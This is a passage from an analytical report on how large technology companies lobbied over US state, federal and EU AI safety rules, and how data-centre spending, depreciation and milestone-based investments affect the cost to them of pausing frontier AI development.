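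Google's formal position was "oppose unless amended" and Meta's was "concerns", according to a legislative analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The Markup (2024) included Microsoft among the technology giants that had sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, but a Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can criticise a bill at length without formally opposing it.

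Amazon seems to have left the argument over the bill to its trade associations. Amazon, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill. But membership is weak evidence of a company's own position. Anthropic was also a member, and it asked for amendments in July and concluded in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

In mid-August Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions. He dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalty for lying to it, and he limited what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred. The week before, Meta's California policy lead, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times reported. The amendments did not win over the industry's associations. Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Amazon, led a coalition that asked the governor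 for a veto, according to *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). After the state Assembly passed the bill, one of the association's directors complained of laws based on "science fiction fantasies". The letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google barely discussed the bill's protections for whistleblowers, The Markup found.

Some Democrats in Congress objected too. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, warned Wiener of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. She noted that Meta had just withheld advanced models from Europe. Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped a company much, since the bill applied to developers that did business in California wherever they were based. Withholding models was a more credible threat, but a company that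 did so would have given up one of the world's largest markets.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it might miss small but dangerous systems and give the public a false sense of security. The companies had mainly objected to California regulating on its own. Newsom partly disagreed with them, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

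### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, the developer of a systemic-risk model writes a risk framework, tests the model before release, brings in outside evaluators in most cases and reports serious incidents.

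Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission could enforce the Act's duties with fines from August 2026. A signature is therefore little evidence that a company likes the rules. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Nvidia was not on the first list of signatories. When Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced on 30 July that Google would sign, he said he was still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

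Meta refused to sign the code, though it still had to comply with the Act. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that parts of it went far beyond the Act. Google and other companies made similar complaints but signed.

Meta does not appear to have signed since. Kaplan announced in October 2026 that he was leaving. *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) links the timing to the Democratic victory that forecasters expected in Washington, not to Europe.

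### The state laws that passed

Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used over 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown switch, and it puts no duties on cloud providers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

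Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. TechCrunch reported that Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, and Chamber of Progress also opposed it. After it became law, a Meta spokesman called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. It is unclear which position reflected Meta's actual view. The law required little that the large labs had not already promised to do voluntarily, so complying may have been easier than its opponents suggested.

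New York legislators passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The AI Alliance, an industry group founded by Meta and IBM, told lawmakers that the bill was unworkable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. These removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced most of the text with language modeled on California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

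By June 2026, Illinois had joined them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists the three states' frontier safety laws as the ones a new federal bill would take over.

In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a wide-ranging AI bill, SB 5, but he signed it. CCIA had warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

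### The attempt to override the states

While contesting these bills one at a time, the companies also asked the federal government for pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI plan. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Meta asked for pre-emption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", and Google wanted pre-emption and a "unified national framework" for frontier models. TechNet proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. OpenAI wanted the national framework to be "purely voluntary".

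In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting national standards to replace them. In June the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the provision, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Much of the lobbying went through INCOMPAS, a trade association whose chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, called the ban "the right policy at the right time for American leadership". Amazon's cloud division and Meta had joined the association's AI group earlier that year, according to Harici's *Big Tech lobbies for a 10-year ban on state-level AI regulations*. All four companies declined to comment, according to AppleInsider.

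The evidence for the companies' own part in this is therefore second-hand, although an association's chief executive does not usually campaign for something its largest members oppose. Public statements from within Microsoft also differed. That same month, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, said that banning regulation would "hold us back" because guidance and reliability controls help the field advance, The Guardian reported.

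On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By August, Meta, Google and OpenAI were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In December, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters at the Capitol that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that federal regulation would be wisest. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed that month. In September 2026 Huang said that no new laws were needed.

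President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

A year later it had achieved little in court. The Justice Department joined a suit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, but Colorado rewrote the law in May 2026 before a judge ruled. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal scheme would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband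 Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these federal moves was a statute. Still, EPIC thought Colorado's new law had lost important safety and testing requirements. Other states may have noticed that the threat of a lawsuit can matter even without a ruling, although Colorado had been arguing about its law since 2024 and might have weakened it anyway.

The first serious proposal in Congress for a national rule came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft. It combined a three-year freeze on state laws about developing AI with federal duties for large developers, which would also expire after three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists the main duties. Labs with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, disclose risk assessments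 before each release, and undergo an independent audit every six months by auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

This was a much better deal for supporters of regulation than the 2025 moratorium, but they mostly rejected it. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed any broad pre-emption, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États*.

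Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a plan to change this to "floor" pre-emption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

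### Testing the "patchwork" argument

The companies argue that a single national rule would be cheaper and fairer than state regulation, and better for competition with China. They say that fifty states will write fifty sets of rules, and that large companies can bear the expense of complying with all of them more easily than small ones, so state regulation ends up protecting the large companies.

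CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes" when the administration published its own framework in March 2026 (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). But most state AI laws deal with subjects such as chatbots, hiring and deepfakes, not with building frontier models. Only a few states have laws on frontier models, and New York deliberately modelled its final text on California's. A lab that reports every incident within 24 hours would meet both states' deadlines.

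The June draft would have left alone state laws on how people use AI, which differ from state to state, and frozen those on how developers build it, which differ much less. This distinction is reasonable because a lab trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training also affects the product people use in Ohio. One can reasonably object to Californians deciding this for the whole country, but that is an objection to one state setting a national standard, which is nearly the opposite of a patchwork of differing state laws.

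CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is mostly a forecast of economic growth and is little guide to developers' compliance costs. It also rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general.

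The claim about small firms is sound economics, but it doesn't fit these laws. If writing and maintaining a safety framework costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.002% for one with sales of $100 billion, so the burden is heavier on the smaller company. But a start-up with $20 million of revenue would pay almost nothing, because it falls below the thresholds of the California and New York laws and of the June draft. Transformer made a similar point about SB 1047, arguing that the big companies opposed it because it squarely targeted them. The amount these companies spend on fighting such laws also suggests that the laws don't protect them from competition.

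Small firms could still suffer indirectly. Many build on models that a larger company gives away, and they would lose out if a company such as Meta stopped releasing weights because of the legal risk. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits over harm. It applies much less to laws that mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents.

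Even granting all of that, the conclusion holds only if a national rule exists. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state laws for a decade and put nothing in their place. TechNet's proposal would have made states wait only until Congress adopted national standards, which sounds more reasonable, but it set no deadline for adopting them. Congress had held many hearings on AI since 2023 without passing a general safety law. If the freeze comes first, the companies also have less reason to help pass the standards, since they already have what they wanted. Kleinman argues in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* that blocking state rules is itself bad for business.

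The companies can fairly reply that waiting also causes problems. In May 2026, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom argued that pre-emption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports. That is a good reason for Congress to act soon, but it does not justify removing state rules before Congress has agreed on federal ones.

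The companies' responses to Trahan's floor can help show what they want. The floor would satisfy a company that mainly wants a serious national safety standard, but not one that mainly wants uniform rules, because California could still go further. A company that wanted as few duties as possible would dislike it most. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original FRONTIER Act in July, when the bill would still have blocked new state duties, though perhaps only because nobody asked it for a comment.

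### Lobbying and election money

All five companies lobby Congress and federal agencies directly. Meta spent the most in 2025, about $26 million. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia's spending was seven times its 2024 total. These figures cover everything the companies lobby about, from taxes to chip exports, and don't list spending on AI safety bills separately.

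US companies may not give their own money to federal candidates. They can run a political action committee (PAC) that passes on limited donations from employees, or give unlimited sums to a super PAC, which may campaign for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them.

Meta was the platform company that spent heavily on state elections. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reports from tax and state filings that Meta put $45 million into a national super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $20 million into another for California. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reports that Meta began with Republicans in Texas, where it was building three data centres, and with at least four races for the Illinois legislature. Meta was apparently concerned about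 a patchwork of state laws. If Congress would not stop the states, Meta could try to change who wrote their laws, and state races are relatively cheap.

Meta's committees refunded the company $25 million in July and August 2026, leaving $40 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which cites The New York Times.

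Two larger networks of super PACs opposed each other in the federal elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and another $100 million was tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Public First wanted stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's main group had raised by September, although Anthropic barred some of its money from use in elections. Neither account names a platform company as a donor. But Amazon and Google were large, non-voting shareholders in Anthropic, while their trade associations opposed the state laws that Anthropic supported.

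PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* totals the federal filings up to 11 November 2026. The table combines its figures with those for Meta's state committees.

| Who | Amount | Where it went | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | $36.0 million | Campaigning for and against federal candidates | PaidForPolitics |
| Public First's network | $26.8 million | Campaigning for and against federal candidates | PaidForPolitics |
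| Meta | $65 million given, $25 million refunded | Super PACs for state elections | Freeman; The Daily Beast |
| Google's PAC | $893,000 | Gifts to candidates | PaidForPolitics |
| Amazon's PAC | $859,000 | Gifts to candidates | PaidForPolitics |
| Microsoft's PAC | $587,000 | Gifts to candidates | PaidForPolitics |

The networks' own figures are higher than those in the table. Public First reports spending over $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The table's totals leave out transfers to other committees, and the groups may also count spending by affiliates that does not appear in these federal filings. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations instead, and finds that AI developers, their executives and investors gave more than $180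 million to such groups.

Much of the money went into one primary, in which Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against him and Public First's spent $15.0 million for him. He lost in June. The victory also hurt his opponents, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Both networks became much more cautious after that. A few days before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in that election.

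On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's success, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent more than $4.1 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Its influence over the winners is uncertain too. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI regulation.

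Data centres probably mattered more to voters than frontier safety did. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 76% opposed a new data centre in their own community, according to International Business Times UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face*. Voters in at least 38 places approved limits or bans on data centres, though NDTV Profit gives the number as 43 cities. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the sitting governor and promised to keep a moratorium on new data-centre approvals until legislators passed protections for water supplies and household electricity bills. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after a campaign that also drew on unease about data centres.

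*Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, quotes a Republican technology consultant who gave the war with Iran and its effects at home, rather than AI, as the main reason for the Democrats' victory. He also said that his party's association with big technology companies had not helped.

Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law, both won seats in the House with support from Public First. They will be able to vote on whether federal law overrides the state laws they wrote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the result. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election. The same rule had made a federal ban on state AI laws hard to pass, and the state laws remain in force as long as Congress is deadlocked.

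## 2025 to 2026: Data-centre spending and the cost of waiting

The data centres that voters turned against in November 2026 are part of the most expensive building programme these companies have ever undertaken. The combined capital expenditure (capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose from $245 billion in 2024 to about $410 billion in 2025. Capex is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly data centres, servers and chips. At the end of October 2026, the four companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald (2026), who tracks spending by the big cloud companies in *Follow the CAPEX*.

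| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.7 billion | $128.3 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | $91.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $75.6 billion | $118.0 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

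The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' accounts, which don't all count the same things. Microsoft and Meta include equipment on finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon subtracts incentives and the proceeds from selling equipment, so its 2025 figure is lower than the $131.8 billion reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy defends spending $200 billion in AI push* (2026). Amazon's figures also include spending on robots and satellites. Nvidia is not in the table because other firms manufacture its chips and its own capital spending is small. Much of the other four companies' spending becomes revenue for Nvidia.

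Six weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, none of the four companies had announced a spending cut in response. Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion, but its head of investor relations, Jonathan Neilson, attributed this to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, as CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars together in 2027, unless there is "some serious 'pacing'" of the AI market.

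These totals leave out some obligations. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

### Amazon's cash and Jassy's case

Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after paying for its operations and its capex. Amazon's fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. It then turned negative, with an outflow of $7.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026 (Amazon, 2026) and $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September (Amazon, 2026). The September outflow occurred because net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion from a year earlier, outpacing cash from operations, which grew 29% to $168.3 billion.

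Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had defended the spending in his April letter to shareholders, when the plan for the year was still $200 billion. In the extract Amazon published, he wrote that the company pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. Data centres then last more than 30 years, and chips and servers last five or six. When the cloud business grows very quickly, each year's spending is larger than the last and exceeds the income from earlier purchases, even if every purchase eventually pays off. Jassy said Amazon went through the same cycle when it first built that business, and liked the result.

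He wrote that Amazon was "not going to be conservative in how we play this", and also argued that it already had customer commitments for "a substantial portion" of its 2026 spending. OpenAI alone had committed to spend over $100 billion. He expected Amazon to start earning on much of the 2026 spending in 2027 and 2028.

Jassy's account of the cash cycle implies, although he did not say so, that Amazon's free cash flow would improve if it stopped ordering new capacity, because the existing machines would keep earning while the bills shrank. Amazon would be hurt if demand fell after it had paid for the machines but before they had earned the money back. A slowdown that the industry planned two years ahead would therefore cost a cloud provider much less than one that began next month, and Amodei and others were asking for one quite soon.

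### From order to obsolescence

A company has to order capacity long before it knows what it will need. Sundar Pichai said in an interview that Mint reported in October 2026, "The compute we have today is a function of decisions I made in 2024". At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Some of these run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). They cover energy and inventory as well as data-centre capacity, but they make it harder for Alphabet to cut spending quickly.

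Once a server is ready for use, its value in the company's accounts starts to fall. The company spreads the server's cost over its expected life and records part of it as an expense each year, which is called depreciation. A server that cost $60,000 and should last six years adds $10,000 a year to expenses, even if it sits idle. Depreciation reduces reported profit but doesn't use up cash, since the company has already paid for the server.

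The server also loses value because better ones come out. Jassy wrote that Amazon's Trainium3 chip offers 30–40% more performance for the money than Trainium2. At those rates, a customer can get the same work done on the new chip for 23–29% less. Unless chips are scarce, the owner of the old chip has to cut its price by about that much to compete. An owner therefore loses more rent when a chip sits idle for six months early in its life than for six months at the end.

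Firms can recover the money only by renting the machines out or using them in products that earn revenue. Borrowing makes this more urgent, because interest is due on schedule however long a safety test takes. Alphabet spent 121% of its operating cash flow on capex in the third quarter, and raised $28.7 billion from selling notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

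### A six-month delay at Alphabet

Alphabet discloses enough to estimate how much depreciation it would charge on idle equipment. Its capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, and it said the vast majority went on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

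Suppose that all $51.4 billion went on technical infrastructure, that the data centres last 20 years on average and that nothing has any resale value at the end. Suppose also that Alphabet has installed everything and then leaves it completely unused for six months. If C is the amount spent, s the share spent on servers, L₁ and L₂ the lives of servers and buildings in years, and t the length of the delay in years, the depreciation is:

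C × t × [s/L₁ + (1 − s)/L₂]

The servers cost $33.4 billion, so they lose $5.6 billion a year, or $2.8 billion in six months. The buildings cost $18.0 billion and lose $0.45 billion in the same period. Together that is about $3.2 billion. The result depends mostly on how long the servers last and how many of them are idle:

| Assumption | Depreciation over six months |
|---|---|
| As above | $3.2 billion |
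| Buildings last 40 years | $3.0 billion |
| Buildings last 7 years | $4.1 billion |
| Servers last 3 years | $6.0 billion |
| Only a fifth of the equipment is idle | $0.6 billion |
| A whole year's capex of $200 billion is idle | $12.6 billion |

Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter. Over six months at that rate, $3.2 billion would be about 4% of its operating income and $12.6 billion about 16%. The larger figure is unlikely without a complete shutdown, because Search, YouTube and the existing Gemini models would still need most of the machines during a pause on training. Alphabet's actual depreciation across all its assets was $8.4 billion in the quarter, 49% more than a year earlier.

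A delay removes the income that was meant to pay for the machines. It does not add to depreciation, since Alphabet would have charged the same $3.2 billion if the machines had been busy. The lost income is probably larger than the depreciation, because rent also has to cover staff, interest and a profit, though idle machines use less electricity.

The six-year life is disputed. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming too long a life for chips on a two-to-three-year product cycle. Amazon had shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of that year, citing the pace of change in AI. If Burry is right, waiting is about twice as expensive as it appears in the companies' accounts. But the shortage of computing in 2026 supported the companies' case, because customers who can't get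 new chips will usually pay for old ones.

The same delay would cost Microsoft roughly as much. According to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), about three quarters of its $45.2 billion of capex in the September quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Spread evenly over a six-year life, that $33.9 billion comes to $2.8 billion every six months.

### When every machine has a queue

Many other customers wanted the machines in 2026, though the example assumes that none did. Jassy wrote in April that Amazon lacked the capacity to meet demand, and that two large customers had each asked to buy all of its 2026 capacity in Graviton, its general-purpose processor. By October Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and Jassy said, "Customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amy Hood of Microsoft said that week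 that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Pichai said it would be "incredibly difficult" to find room for a commercial customer who wanted capacity in 2027.

If a lab paused under these conditions, its cloud provider might lose very little. If a lab that pays $1 billion a month stopped for six months and its machines sat idle, the provider would lose $6 billion. If other customers took 90% of the machines at the same price, it would lose $600 million. Take-or-pay terms, such as those Anthropic has signed, would reduce the loss further.

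Revenue growth supports the three executives' claims that computing was scarce, though all three were selling it and so had reason to say so. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39%, Microsoft's Azure by 48% and Google Cloud by 103%. Google was also renting chips from SpaceX, which suggests it had little spare capacity of its own.

The argument is much weaker if several labs slow down together. Other labs are among the customers most able to take over a large training cluster, but in a coordinated pause they would be giving up machines too. Businesses and consumers could absorb some of the capacity by using existing models more. Pichai said Google was short of capacity even to serve Gemini 4 Argon, the model it had just released. It is much harder to say whether businesses and consumers would keep increasing their use for long without better models. The shortage may also end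 before a pause happens, because the companies are adding capacity quickly. Amazon expects to double its total power by the end of 2027.

Reletting also causes a problem for a lab that pauses alone in the hope of making AI safer. Its provider could rent the same chips to a competitor, which could then train its next model sooner. Amazon, for example, supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if one paused, Amazon could offer its chips to the other.

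Without a cloud business, Meta could not rent out spare machines in this way. It has to earn its money back through advertising and its own Muse models, which it said were not yet profitable at scale. Meta's free cash flow in the third quarter was −$2.1 billion (Meta, 2026). A pause could leave some of its training machines mostly idle, although its systems for selecting posts and advertisements could use part of the capacity.

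Google needs its computing for its own AI research and also has cloud customers waiting for it. Pichai told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in October that the cloud business was "forgoing short-term revenues" so that Google could support frontier AI development. He said that giving its researchers enough computing was "ground zero" and that the company would not do it any other way. By his account, a pause on frontier training would raise Google's cloud revenue in the short term, because Google could sell the computing its researchers were no longer using.

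Google chooses the research anyway. Pichai argued that working at the frontier lets a company see new capabilities earlier, and that the best models help to build their successors. He had reason to sound committed, because the interviewer had asked whether Google still wanted to compete at the frontier. But he was describing a real expense, and it suggests that Google moves fast more because it fears falling behind than because it needs to keep chips busy.

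### Microsoft's new terms with OpenAI

Microsoft's original licence from OpenAI did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board could decide when the lab had reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which required systems capable of producing about $100 billion of profit for early investors. This exclusion gave Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to progress quickly towards AGI but to announce late that it had reached it.

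On 28 October 2025 the two companies replaced these terms as part of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, would last until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

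OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Nadella had worried about depending on OpenAI's progress, and this freedom reduced that dependence but also made Microsoft more of a competitor.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud. By October Amazon was offering GPT-6 Astra and several other OpenAI models on Bedrock. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's capped payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, regardless of technological progress.

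Microsoft no longer loses revenue when OpenAI reaches AGI, because the payment terms no longer depend on it. But the payments stop on a fixed date. If Microsoft's share is the reported 20%, $50 billion of OpenAI sales in 2030 would bring it $10 billion, and the same sales in 2031 would bring it nothing. A year's delay in sales would therefore permanently reduce what Microsoft receives, unless the payments would have reached their cap before 2030 anyway, in which case the delay would only postpone them.

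### Money that arrives with milestones

Several of the largest investments of 2025 and 2026 came in instalments. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first $10 billion would follow the first gigawatt, so postponing a data centre would also postpone the investment tied to it.

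The companies never signed a final contract for that plan. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI instead, and Huang said in March that the full $100 billion was probably "not in the cards".

Amazon promised $50 billion in the same funding round, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI agreed to spend a further $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years. The Information reported that the later payment could depend on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI. If the report is accurate, OpenAI would have a financial reason to reach AGI sooner, although it could also satisfy Amazon by going public, which doesn't require a more powerful model.

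On 20 April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion in Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. It may invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches commercial milestones, which neither company described. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Days later Bloomberg reported that Google would invest $10 billion in Anthropic, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets.

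Milestones protect the investor, who can keep the money if the lab misses them, but they shift some of the cost of a delay to the lab. If Anthropic reached all of Amazon's milestones six months late, it would go without $20 billion for half a year. At a cost of capital of 10% a year, that would cost it about $1 billion. A lab that expects tens of billions of dollars in revenue can bear such a loss. A delay is much more serious if the milestones have deadlines and a late lab loses the money altogether, or if the lab needs the instalment to pay its next computing bill.

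Anthropic could reach a commercial milestone, such as a sales target, with the models it already has. A pause on training would not stop it from selling them, but a ban on releases would. The companies could also have tied a payment to passing an outside safety test, but none of the published terms does so.

The labs' own spending commitments probably put more pressure on them than the instalments do. In his April letter, Jassy put the annual revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $30 billion, based on press reports and their current rate of sales. By then OpenAI had promised to spend $138 billion with Amazon under two contracts lasting seven and eight years, an average of about $18 billion a year. This was in addition to the $250 billion for Azure. Contracts of that size make sense only if OpenAI's revenue keeps growing quickly, so a lab that signs them has much less room to slow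 down later.

### Circular financing

Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI is the clearest example of circular financing, in which a supplier's own money helps pay for its products. In August 2025 Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion in OpenAI in exchange for shares and received about $35 billion in orders, so it would have financed about 29% of its own sale.

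In October 2025 AMD, a rival chip designer, rewarded speed more explicitly by giving OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain levels. The first stage is tied to installing the first gigawatt.

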